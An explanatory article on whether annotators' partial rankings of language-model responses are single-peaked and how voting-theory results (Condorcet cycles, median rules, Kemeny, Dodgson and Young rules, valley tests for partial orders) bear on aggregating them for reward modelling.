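# Are annotators' partial rankings single-peaked, and when can they be aggregated for reward modelling?

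## What are partial rankings, and what makes rankings single-peaked?

A partial ranking puts some of the items in a set in order and leaves other pairs tied or uncompared. Complete rankings from a group of people are single-peaked if the items can be placed on one line, the same for everybody, so that each person ranks items lower and lower moving away from their favourite in either direction. The idea comes from voting theory, and Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, trace it to a 1948 paper by the economist Duncan Black. They illustrate it with tax rates. It would be surprising if a politician whose favourite rate is 20 per cent put 70 per cent second and 40 per cent third. Developers of language models now need such ideas because they train their models on the judgements of many people, who often disagree and who each judge only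 a little of the material.

### How a reward model is made

Developers can't write down a formula for a good answer, but people can tell a better answer from a worse one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such comparisons into a training signal.

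Suppose a user asks whether she may take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The developer gives this prompt to a language model that can already follow instructions and samples three responses. The first refuses and sends her to a doctor (R), the second answers with caveats (C), and the third answers plainly (P). The developer then asks people, called annotators, which responses they prefer. From many such judgements on many prompts, the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives each response to a prompt a score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey. Finally, the developer trains the original model on responses it generates and the reward model scores. The training makes high-scoring responses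 more likely, with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

The fitting step rests on a formula. Write P(x≻y) for the win rate of x against y, the share of annotators who prefer response x to response y. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the win rate depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(x≻y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores correspond to an even split among annotators, a lead of one point to a win rate of about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to about 88 per cent. For each recorded comparison, the training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen response's lead grows. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the win rates or the loss.

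The formula gives each response one score, regardless of who the annotator is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When annotators really do want different things, fitting the scores combines their preferences, whether or not the developer sees it that way. In the ideal case, it orders responses by their average win rate. Disagreement is common even in a small and carefully selected team. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. That figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from slips and near-ties and how much from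 real differences of opinion.

### Why annotators see only some pairs

A set of m responses contains m(m−1)/2 pairs, so four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36. The InstructGPT team covered every pair in a set by asking a labeler to rank between four and nine responses at once. Few projects ask labelers for this much. Lambert puts the cost of serious data collection at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and a model can always generate another response. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe the data as a sparse set of comparisons from a small subset of evaluators.

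Some public datasets also have only one annotator per prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report this for PRISM and for HH, a large older dataset, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. PRISM collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Each participant wrote their own opening prompt and rated responses from up to four models (*PRISM-X*, 2026), and nobody else judged that set of responses. Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, includes 2,582 prompts on which at least ten people judged the same responses.

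*Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (Fitzsimmons and Lackner, 2019) gives two reasons for gaps in a ranking, both taken from earlier work on voting. An annotator may be unable or unwilling to decide, for instance between two paraphrases of one answer, or she may have a clear preference that nobody has asked about. In reward modelling, the second reason must account for a large share of the gaps, since an interface that shows two responses cannot record an opinion about a third. It is then natural to assume, as Fitzsimmons and Lackner do, that each annotator has a complete ranking and that her partial ranking records only some of it.

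### Four kinds of order

Different forms of feedback leave different parts of an annotator's ranking unspecified. The table shows this for the three responses to the ibuprofen question. The symbol ≻ means "preferred to" and ∼ means "tied with".

| Kind of order | Definition | Feedback that yields it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total order | A complete ranking without ties | Full ranking | C ≻ P ≻ R |
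| Weak order | A ranking that may contain ties | Numerical ratings | C 80, P 80, R 35, so C ∼ P ≻ R |
| Top order | Some best responses in order, all others tied last | Choice of the best of N | "C is best", so C ≻ P ∼ R |
| Partial order | A set of comparisons, closed under transitivity | Loose pairwise comparisons | C ≻ R, nothing about P |

"Closed under transitivity" means that an annotator who prefers C to P and P to R counts as preferring C to R, even if nobody asked her to compare C and R. Two comparisons can therefore be enough to rank three items. If she also says she prefers R to C, her answers contain a cycle and don't form even a partial order.

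Every total order is also a weak order, and every weak order is also a partial order. In a weak order, if P is tied with both C and R, then C and R are tied with each other. The lone comparison C ≻ R breaks this rule, since C beats R even though P is compared with neither, so it is a partial order but not a weak order. A hand count gives 19 partial orders on three responses, of which 13 are weak orders. The other six are the lone comparisons, which an annotator supplies when she sees only two of the three responses.

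Ratings, like rankings, can leave some pairs of responses unordered. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. Two responses could get the same score, and if they tied for the highest, one was randomly marked as chosen. In Community Alignment, an annotator picks the best of four responses, which settles only the three of the six pairs that include the winner. The tie among the other three responses reflects missing information more than indifference, since an annotator who picks C doesn't say whether she prefers R or P.

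### The axis and the peak

The three responses to the ibuprofen question fall naturally in order from most cautious to most frank, as R, C, P. A left-to-right ordering like this is called an axis if all annotators share it. Researchers sometimes design responses to lie along an axis. For a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues prepared three responses to each of 60 everyday prompts. Two represented opposite poles of a value dimension, such as traditional and secular, and the third was a balance between them.

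A total order is single-peaked on an axis if, moving away from the annotator's favourite in either direction, each response ranks below the one before it. Of the six possible rankings of three responses, four are single-peaked on a given axis.

| Ranking | Path along the axis R, C, P | Single-peaked? |
|---|---|---|
| R ≻ C ≻ P | Falls all the way | Yes |
| C ≻ R ≻ P | Peaks at C, with refusal second | Yes |
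| C ≻ P ≻ R | Peaks at C, with the plain answer second | Yes |
| P ≻ C ≻ R | Rises all the way | Yes |
| R ≻ P ≻ C | Dips at C | No |
| P ≻ R ≻ C | Dips at C | No |

The two rankings that fail put the middle response last. Fitzsimmons and Lackner call this dip a v-valley (V-valley from here on), meaning a response that ranks below one response on its left and another on its right. Elkind and colleagues prove that a total order is single-peaked on an axis exactly when it contains no V-valley. They also give an equivalent test, often easier to use, which requires an annotator's best response, best two, best three and so on to each occupy an unbroken stretch of the axis. The ranking R ≻ P ≻ C fails this test because the best two responses, R and P, have C between them.

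A ranking with a V-valley can be rational. An annotator may think a chatbot should either answer a medical question or decline it, because a hedged answer has the risks of answering and is as useless as declining. She therefore ranks the hedged answer last, even though it lies between the other two on the axis of caution, so her ranking is not single-peaked on that axis.

Single-peakedness assigns no distances to the responses, and an annotator whose favourite is C may put either neighbour second. It describes how one person's liking changes from response to response, so an electorate split into two hostile camps at the ends of an axis can satisfy it perfectly. Zhang and colleagues scored each participant by the responses she chose and found that the scores formed a single hump centred near "balanced". That hump shows how participants are spread along a value dimension, not whether each participant's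 ranking is single-peaked.

Single-peakedness becomes more restrictive as the number of responses grows. For a given axis on m responses, only 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) explains that the response ranked last must be at one of the two ends of the axis. Once that response is removed, the next-to-last must be at one of the two new ends, and so on, which gives m−1 two-way choices before only the top response remains. That allows 8 of 24 rankings for four responses and 256 of 362,880 for nine.

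If ten annotators each ranked four responses at random, all ten rankings would fit a given axis with probability (8/24)^10, or 1 in 59,049, because 8 of the 24 possible rankings fit that axis. Four responses have only 12 different axes, since an axis and its mirror image admit the same rankings, so the chance that some axis fits all ten rankings is below 1 in 4,900.

Any one ranking is single-peaked on some axis. For example, R ≻ P ≻ C falls steadily along the axis R, P, C. The condition can fail only for a profile, the collection of all annotators' rankings of one set of responses, because those rankings must all be single-peaked on the same axis.

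### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose now that three annotators have ranked all three responses:

- Ada: R ≻ C ≻ P
- Ben: C ≻ P ≻ R
- Dora: P ≻ R ≻ C

The simplest way to combine them is the majority relation, which places x above y when more annotators prefer x to y than y to x. Ada and Dora outvote Ben to put R above C, Ada and Ben outvote Dora to put C above P, and Ben and Dora outvote Ada to put P above R. The majority relation therefore forms a cycle, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785.

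A reward model cannot agree with the majority on every pair here, because its scores would have to satisfy r(R) > r(C) > r(P) > r(R), which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows more generally that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that, under mild assumptions, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Those assumptions must exclude annotators whose rankings are all single-peaked on the same axis, since Black showed that strict majorities among such rankings never form a cycle.

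Only Dora's ranking dips at C. Choosing a different axis would not make the profile single-peaked, because each of the three responses is ranked last by someone, and that person's ranking would dip if the response were in the middle.

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any replacement for majority voting has limits. When there are at least three alternatives, no procedure can turn every possible profile into a consistent collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, deciding each pair only from how individuals rank that pair, and not simply copying one person.

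Majority voting meets the last three of these demands but fails because it produces a cycle instead of a ranking for some profiles. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual lesson from Arrow's theorem, that the collective choice between two alternatives should be allowed to depend partly on how people rank the others. Another option is to drop the demand that the procedure handle every profile, which is called Unrestricted Domain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*. A domain restriction limits which combinations of rankings can occur, and single-peakedness is the best-known example.

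A domain restriction such as single-peakedness is an assumption about annotators' rankings, so a developer cannot simply choose it as she would a voting rule. If the rankings violate the restriction, any guarantee that depends on it no longer applies. The restriction would be simple to check if every annotator ranked every response. With ratings, best-of-four choices and scattered pairs, a developer can check only whether the missing parts could be filled in so that all the rankings fit one axis. The two questions are therefore whether annotators' rankings are single-peaked, as far as partial rankings can show, and when a developer can combine these partial rankings into a consistent order of responses for a reward model to learn.

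## Why do single-peaked rankings make majority aggregation tractable?

If every annotator ranks every response to a prompt, and all the rankings are single-peaked on the same axis, the majority preferences between pairs of responses form one consistent ranking. A developer can also pick the winner in a way that gives annotators no reason to lie about their favourites. Several voting rules that can be impractically slow on arbitrary rankings run quickly on single-peaked ones. For reward models, the consistent ranking matters far more than the speed.

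### Nested groups of annotators

Take any three responses x, y and z, in that order along the axis. Single-peaked rankings have no V-valleys, so nobody ranks y last of the three. This has two consequences:

- An annotator who prefers x to y also prefers x to z. She already ranks y below x, so she can't rank it below z too. Her ranking must be x ≻ y ≻ z.
- An annotator who prefers x to z also prefers y to z. Otherwise she would rank x above z and z above y, which puts y in a valley.

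Everyone who prefers x to y therefore belongs to the group that prefers x to z, and everyone in that group belongs to the group that prefers y to z. A group can't outnumber one that contains it, so

P(x≻y) ≤ P(x≻z) ≤ P(y≻z).

If the number of annotators is odd, no pair can tie, so each of these win rates is above or below one half. Since the win rates never decrease from left to right, only four patterns of above and below are possible.

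| P(x≻y) | P(x≻z) | P(y≻z) | Majority relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Below ½ | Below ½ | z ≻ y ≻ x |
| Below ½ | Below ½ | Above ½ | y ≻ z ≻ x |
| Below ½ | Above ½ | Above ½ | y ≻ x ≻ z |
| Above ½ | Above ½ | Above ½ | x ≻ y ≻ z |

All four are rankings, because the inequality rules out both possible cycles. A cycle of x over y, y over z and z over x would need P(x≻y) above one half and P(x≻z) below it. The opposite cycle would need P(x≻z) above one half and P(y≻z) below it.

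Longer cycles are impossible too. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle of three, and if a beats c, then a, c and d do. Repeating this step shortens a cycle of any length to three. With an odd number of annotators, the majority relation therefore ranks all the responses from first to last.

The four majority rankings in the table are the only rankings of x, y and z that are single-peaked on this axis, so the majority ranking is single-peaked too. Elkind and colleagues prove this differently. But the majority ranking need not match any annotator's ranking. For example, we can add a one-word answer (W) to the frank end of the ibuprofen axis. If three annotators rank R ≻ C ≻ P ≻ W, C ≻ P ≻ W ≻ R and P ≻ C ≻ R ≻ W, the majority ranking is C ≻ P ≻ R ≻ W, which none of them submitted.

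With an even number of annotators, majority comparisons can tie. Suppose two annotators rank C ≻ R ≻ P and two rank P ≻ C ≻ R. All four prefer C to R, but P ties with both. The strict majorities still contain no cycle, and a reward model can agree with them by scoring C above R. It can't also represent both ties, because P's score would have to equal both C's score and R's lower score.

### The median peak

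Suppose five annotators rank the three responses to the ibuprofen question. One ranks them R ≻ C ≻ P, one C ≻ R ≻ P, one C ≻ P ≻ R, and two P ≻ C ≻ R. The three win rates in the inequality are P(R≻C) = 1/5, P(R≻P) = 2/5 and P(C≻P) = 3/5, which is the pattern in the second row of the table. Most annotators therefore prefer C to both R and P, and P to R, so the majority ranking is C ≻ P ≻ R. Counting only first choices would leave C and P tied with two each.

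C is a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other response by majority. According to *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009), Black imagined a committee voting on motions and found that the motion at the median could defeat every other by a simple majority. To apply his result, we order the annotators by where their favourite responses, or peaks, fall on the axis. In the example the peaks are R, C, C, P, P, so the median is C.

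With an odd number of annotators, the median annotator's peak wins a majority vote against any other response. The median annotator prefers it to any response on its left, and so does everyone whose peak is at the same place or further right, because their rankings fall as they move left from their own peaks. Together, these annotators make up more than half of the total. The same argument, reversed, applies to responses on its right.

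With an even number of annotators, there are two middle peaks, and neither they nor any response between them loses a majority vote to another response. Elkind and colleagues give an example with five alternatives, a to e, and six voters whose peaks are a, a, b, d, d and e. The unbeaten alternatives are b, c and d, even though c is nobody's favourite. In Black's committee, the chair would settle such a tie.

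A developer can also use the median to find the rest of the ranking. If she removes the winner, C, the five annotators' favourites among the remaining responses are R, R, P, P, P. The median is now P, which takes second place. The rankings stay single-peaked after each removal, so she can repeat the step until every response is ranked. The winner depends only on the annotators' favourites, but the lower places also depend on the rest of their rankings.

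A consistent majority ranking may not put the compromise first. If three annotators rank R ≻ C ≻ P and two rank P ≻ C ≻ R, the median peak is R, so the majority ranking puts refusal first, even though everyone ranks C second. Single-peakedness makes the majority ranking consistent, but the developer still has to decide whether to follow it.

### What annotators could gain by lying

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that with three or more possible winners, any strategyproof rule that accepts all rankings is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets her favourite.

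This result does not apply to the median because the median needs to work only on single-peaked rankings. The annotator whose favourite is R would prefer a winner to the left of C, but her peak is already to the left of C. Reporting a peak further right can only leave the median where it is or move it away from her. Likewise, the two annotators who favour P cannot move the median towards P by misreporting their peaks, and the two who favour C already have the winner they want.

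Unlike the median, the average lets a person pull the result closer to their own ideal by exaggerating. Suppose a developer asks five people for the ideal length of an answer, and their honest replies are 100, 200, 200, 300 and 300 words, which average 220. If one of the people who want 300 words said 700 instead, the average would rise to exactly 300, while the median would stay at 200.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied strategyproof rules that use only voters' peaks, treat voters alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers some other one. He showed that every such rule picks the median of the voters' peaks and some fixed extra ballots, so a designer can choose only where to place the extra ballots, which are fewer than the voters. According to Elkind and colleagues, later work showed that the restriction to peaks was unnecessary.

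The extra ballots let a developer bias the result without giving annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. With five annotators, she could add three fixed ballots for refusal and one for the plain answer. The plain answer would then win only if at least four annotators ranked it first, while refusal would need only two votes. Adding two fixed ballots at each end instead would leave the ordinary median, because they would cancel out.

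These guarantees depend on what annotators may report. Suppose the developer instead collects full rankings and counts majorities, and the two annotators who favour P both falsely report P ≻ R ≻ C. These rankings put the middle option, C, last, so they aren't single-peaked, and they turn C's 4–1 win over R into a 3–2 loss. C still beats P and P still beats R, so the majorities form a cycle and C is no longer the clear winner. The median peak doesn't change, because both annotators still report P as their favourite. To get strategyproofness, a developer should fix the axis in advance and either ask only for favourites or reject rankings that aren't single-peaked on that axis.

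*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that people who annotate data for language models have reason to misreport once they understand how their answers will be combined. Contractors paid by the hour may not know or care about this, but a public consultation about a chatbot's politics would attract people who do.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one such person can cause an existing method for learning from diverse labelers to produce a model that is almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The paper models each labeler's preferences as a weighted sum of known features of the responses. In its worst-case example, one labeler disagrees sharply with the rest and claims a strong liking for a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

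Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The method they propose in response also uses a median. It estimates each labeler's feature weights separately, takes the median of the estimates, and chooses a model cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. This is approximately strategyproof if, among other conditions, the available models can vary each feature independently of the others. As with single-peakedness, avoiding the impossibility result depends on an assumption about the setting, which a developer would have to check.

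### Kemeny, Dodgson and Young

When majorities form a cycle, a developer needs another way to choose. Three well-known rules follow the majority where it is consistent and are designed to stay close to it otherwise. The table applies them to the five annotators, whose majority ranking is C ≻ P ≻ R.

| Rule | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | The ranking with the fewest disagreements with annotators, counted pair by pair | C ≻ P ≻ R, with 5 disagreements |
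| Dodgson | The response that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours in annotators' rankings to become the Condorcet winner | C needs 0, P needs 1, R needs 3 |
| Young | The response that becomes unbeaten after removing the fewest annotators | C needs 0, P needs 1, R needs 3 |

The Kemeny rule shows most clearly why cycles make computation hard. A ranking disagrees with every annotator who prefers the opposite order on a pair, so it has the fewest disagreements on that pair when it follows the majority order. In the example, the minorities number 1, 2 and 2, so every ranking has at least five disagreements. The majority ranking has exactly five. Any other ranking reverses at least one majority and has more. For example, C ≻ R ≻ P and P ≻ C ≻ R each have six.

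This reasoning works whenever the majority relation is a ranking, which single-peakedness guarantees for an odd number of annotators. The developer counts votes on each pair and sorts the responses by how many others each one beats. She doesn't need to know the axis. With an even number of annotators, some pairs may tie, but any ranking that respects the strict majorities is a Kemeny ranking, however it orders the tied pairs.

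This shortcut fails when the majorities form a cycle, as they did for Ada, Ben and Dora. Each of them is outvoted 2–1 on one of the three pairs. No ranking can match all three majorities, and the best possible score is four disagreements, which only the three rankings they submitted achieve. With many responses, cycles can overlap, and finding a Kemeny ranking means choosing which majorities to overrule so that every cycle is broken with the fewest added disagreements.

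This problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast on all large inputs. Deciding whether a given response wins under Dodgson's or Young's rule is also NP-hard. Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2015) prove in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections* that when rankings are single-peaked, an algorithm can find the winners under all three rules in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

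For an odd number of annotators, Brandt and colleagues' result follows from the median, since all three rules choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. With an even number, Kemeny and Young choose all the unbeaten responses, but Dodgson's rule may choose only some of them. Suppose one annotator ranks C ≻ R ≻ P and another ranks P ≻ C ≻ R. C and P are both unbeaten, but making C the outright winner takes one swap in the second ranking, while P needs two swaps in the first, so only C wins under Dodgson's rule. Brandt and colleagues show that every Dodgson winner lies between the two middle peaks, and that its score can always be found by changing at most two annotators' rankings. Their algorithm therefore checks pairs of annotators instead of every possible combination of swaps.

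A reward model has to order all the responses, so a developer may also want scores for the responses that don't win. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) shows that these scores are fast to compute for all three rules when the rankings are single-peaked. The Dodgson algorithm takes the axis as given. For complete rankings, a computer can find an axis in time proportional to the amount of data, but for partial rankings the search can be NP-complete.

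Single-peakedness also helps attackers. Planning a successful bribe under Kemeny's rule is NP-hard in general, and some researchers had hoped that this kind of difficulty would protect elections. Brandt and colleagues show that the planning takes only polynomial time when rankings are single-peaked and all voters cost the same to bribe. Among the five annotators, the cheapest bribe is to pay one person who favours C to name P, which moves the median to P. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because a bribed annotator no longer acts on her own preferences about the responses.

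### Nine responses or a hundred

The speed may be of little use to a developer. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine responses at once, and a computer can score every possible ranking of nine responses under Kemeny's rule with about 13 million additions, which takes well under a second.

The best Kemeny ranking can also be found without checking every ranking. The method finds the best ranking of every pair of responses, then of every set of three, and so on, trying each member of a set in last place and reusing the results for smaller sets. For m responses, this takes m × 2^(m−1) trials, which is 2,304 for nine responses and about 10 million for twenty. Young's rule is also manageable when few people judge each prompt, since ten annotators form only 1,024 subsets. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* notes that Dodgson winners are also easy to find when the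 number of candidates has a fixed limit, though it describes all three rules as unlikely to be practical in general.

The NP-hardness of Kemeny's rule doesn't matter for ordinary reward-model data, because it describes how computing time grows on large inputs, and a set of nine responses is small. A developer with complete rankings could run the rule on every prompt whether or not the rankings were single-peaked. Single-peakedness would still guarantee that the result agrees with the majority on every pair, so she would never have to overrule one majority to satisfy another.

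Hardness starts to matter when many people judge one large, shared set. A developer might want to rank a hundred models by users' preferences, rank several hundred policy statements submitted by the public, or choose among candidate principles for a constitution, a written list of rules that guides a model's training. At fifty items, the method that builds up from smaller sets needs about 28 quadrillion trials. Specialised software can solve many large instances much faster, but it isn't guaranteed to solve every one. If the rankings were single-peaked, a hundred items would require only 4,950 majority counts and a sort.

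Large sets are also less likely to fit one axis. Models differ in accuracy, tone, speed and price, and two users who weigh these differently have no reason to share a left-to-right order. Statements about a single question, such as how much medical advice a chatbot should give, are more likely to fit. But hardly anyone would rank a hundred statements from best to worst, so the developer would have to work with partial rankings.

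## What does single-peaked mean when comparisons are missing?

When annotators leave some pairs of responses uncompared, a developer can check only whether their full rankings could be single-peaked. A completion of a partial order is a total order that keeps its comparisons and adds the missing ones. A profile is possibly single-peaked if there is one axis on which every annotator's partial order has a single-peaked completion. The definition comes from a 2014 conference paper by Lackner, which Fitzsimmons and Lackner later expanded.

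Missing comparisons can hide a violation of single-peakedness. Of the three annotators whose majorities formed a cycle, only Dora, who ranked P ≻ R ≻ C, had a dip on the axis R, C, P. Suppose the developer had asked her only about P and R. Her partial order, P ≻ R, can be completed as P ≻ C ≻ R, which is single-peaked on this axis, as are Ada's and Ben's rankings. The profile would therefore be possibly single-peaked, even though Dora's real ranking is not single-peaked on this axis. The completion also ranks C above R, whereas Dora ranked R above C, and changing that one vote removes the cycle.

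### Why not require every completion to fit?

A stricter definition avoids this problem. A profile is necessarily single-peaked on an axis if every completion of every annotator's partial order is single-peaked on it. Dora's lone comparison fails this test because one of its completions, P ≻ R ≻ C, is not single-peaked on the axis. Fitzsimmons and Lackner set this definition aside as extremely restrictive, since annotators would have to supply almost complete rankings.

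Requiring that no completion contain a V-valley is restrictive. Take any response that is not at an end of the axis. If there is a response on each side that the annotator has not ranked it above, some completion puts both of them above it and creates a V-valley. She must therefore have ranked it above everything on its left or above everything on its right. With nine responses, this takes at least 16 of the 36 comparisons, including those that follow by transitivity, and not every set of 16 is enough.

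The requirement is stricter for rankings with ties. Fitzsimmons and Lackner's result for this case implies that no more than two responses can share a place, so at most 4 of the 36 pairs can be tied. A best-of-four choice never meets it, whatever the axis, because at least one of the three losing responses lies in the interior of the axis and the annotator hasn't ranked it above anything. Most feedback for reward models would fail for lack of information, so only the "possibly" version is useful in practice.

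### V-valleys and U-valleys

With the one-word answer (W) included again, the axis runs R, C, P, W. We can picture each response as a post on the axis, taller the more the annotator likes it. Her comparisons show which post is taller for only some pairs.

A V-valley is then a post with a taller post on each side. A U-valley has four posts, with the left outer post taller than one inner post and the right outer post taller than the other inner post. The annotator need not have compared the two inner posts with each other.

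| Comparisons | Pattern on the axis R, C, P, W |
|---|---|
| R ≻ C and P ≻ C | V-valley at C |
| R ≻ C and W ≻ P | U-valley, with each outer response above its neighbour |
| R ≻ P and W ≻ C | U-valley, with each outer response above the farther inner one |
| C ≻ R and W ≻ P | Neither |

The U-valley is a problem because a single-peaked ranking always puts one of the two outer responses last. If the annotator prefers R to C and W to P, neither of the outer responses, R and W, can be last, so C or P must be. Whichever is last ranks below both R and W, which creates a V-valley. Every completion of her answers therefore contains a V-valley, even though she has not stated one.

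Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove that a partial order has a single-peaked completion on a given axis exactly when it contains neither kind of valley. It is easy to see why a valley rules out such a completion. Completing a ranking only adds comparisons, so a V-valley remains and a U-valley becomes a V-valley.

In rankings with ties, such as those from numerical ratings, a developer only needs to look for V-valleys. Ratings that put R above C and W above P also compare C with P. If C scores no higher than P, W also beats C, so C is in a V-valley. If C scores higher than P, R also beats P, so P is in a V-valley.

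### Filling in a ranking from the bottom

The other half of the proof is a procedure that builds a single-peaked completion whenever there are no valleys. It fills the ranking from last place upwards:

1. Take the rightmost response that has no place yet. If the annotator hasn't ranked it above any other unplaced response, give it the lowest free place.
2. Otherwise, give that place to the leftmost unplaced response.
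3. Repeat until every response has a place.

Suppose an annotator has made two comparisons, P ≻ C and W ≻ R.

| Unplaced responses | Rightmost response | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| R, C, P, W | W beats R | R goes fourth |
| C, P, W | W beats neither C nor P | W goes third |
| C, P | P beats C | C goes second |
| P | P is the only one left | P goes first |

The resulting ranking, P ≻ C ≻ W ≻ R, respects both comparisons. It is single-peaked because each response was at one end of the unplaced stretch when it was placed, so no response ranks below others on both sides of it.

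Step 2 can fail only if the leftmost response also beats an unplaced response, so that both ends beat something. If both ends beat the same response, the three form a V-valley. If they beat two different responses that lie between them, the four form a U-valley. If one end beats the other, then by transitivity it also beats whatever the other end beats, which again gives a V-valley. The procedure therefore never gets stuck on a partial order without valleys. With R ≻ C and W ≻ P, the procedure fails at once because neither R nor W can go last.

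The completed ranking shows that the annotator's answers are consistent with the axis, but she did not give that ranking herself. Her two comparisons also fit P ≻ W ≻ C ≻ R and W ≻ P ≻ C ≻ R. If the procedure tried the leftmost response first, it would return the second of these, and the favourite it assigns to her would change from P to W. A developer who found the median peak from such completions could get a different winner just by reversing the direction of the search.

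Once the axis is fixed, the developer can check each annotator separately. Nine responses contain only 126 sets of four, so even the slow method of inspecting every set is manageable. Without a given axis, the problem is NP-complete.

### Never shown, skipped or judged equal

A comparison may be missing because the annotator never saw the pair, saw it but declined to choose, or judged the two responses equal. So far, we have treated all three cases as blanks that a completion may fill either way. Fitzsimmons and Lackner note that their algorithms work the same way whether a tie means indifference or missing information, though the two imply different things about the annotator's preferences.

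A judgement of "equal" gives information that a missing comparison does not, and it can change the result of the test. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures*, a 2017 paper on university admissions, makes the general point that indifference constrains a ranking more than incomparability does. Suppose an annotator prefers R to C and P to W. If nobody has asked her to compare C and W, the completion R ≻ C ≻ P ≻ W is single-peaked. If she has judged C and W equal, then P must also beat C, because it beats W. C then ranks below both R and P, so no completion fits the axis. This assumes that her ties are transitive, which they may not be if "equal" only means "too close to tell".

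*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on learning from human feedback, distinguished ties from pairs that raters could not compare. Raters saw pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games, and could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. The researchers counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that a rater could not compare. Under the usual loss, the half votes pull the two clips' scores together, while a dropped pair has no effect on them.

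More recent projects differ in what they let annotators say:

- *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes an evaluation in which annotators could choose "Tie", which counted as half a win.
- *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offered "Tie" and a separate label, "Both bad / cannot judge". That label covers both a verdict on the responses and the lack of one, and two bad answers can still differ in quality.
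- Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, gave annotators six grades of preference and no way to call two responses equal. If anyone marked neither response as valid, the team removed the sample.

The HelpSteer3 data still contain ties. Wang and colleagues average the three scores that agree most and round to the nearest whole number. Under their filters, the result is zero, a tie, only when two annotators slightly favour one response and the third slightly favours the other. None of the three rated the responses equal, and a majority count would record a 2–1 win. The team excluded these samples from reward-model training.

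A forced choice can also create a valley. Suppose an annotator likes P best and finds R and C equally good. Her ranking, P ≻ R ∼ C, has a single-peaked completion. But if she must choose between R and C and happens to pick R, C ranks below both its neighbours on the axis, and her ranking appears not to be single-peaked. Such cases may not be rare. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. For the typical pair of models with enough votes, 11.4 per cent of judgements were ties, and ties were more common when the models were closely matched.

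### When ties are real

Some ties reflect real indifference. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) inferred people's preferences from their choices in an experiment, and in one group 83 per cent of the inferred preferences included at least one indifference. Possible single-peakedness may be too lenient for such ties, because it lets the developer break each one whichever way suits the axis.

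Black's original definition treats a tie as equal liking. Each annotator must have one favourite, and her liking must fall strictly as responses get farther from it on either side, so she can tie two responses only if they lie on opposite sides of the peak. Single-plateaued preferences, which Black introduced later, also allow a tie among several neighbouring favourites. Elkind and colleagues point out that authors disagree on whether these preferences may include ties between responses on opposite sides of the plateau. The table uses Fitzsimmons and Lackner's definition, which allows them.

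| Ranking on the axis R, C, P, W | Black's definition | Single-plateaued | Possibly single-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C ≻ R ∼ P ≻ W | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C ∼ P ≻ W ≻ R | No | Yes | Yes |
| R ≻ C ≻ P ∼ W | No | No | Yes |

The ranking R ≻ C ≻ P ∼ W is possibly single-peaked, because a completion can put P above W, but it fails both older definitions. The annotator's liking falls from R to C to P and then levels off, perhaps because she finds any answer without caveats equally unacceptable. Black's definition does not allow this levelling off.

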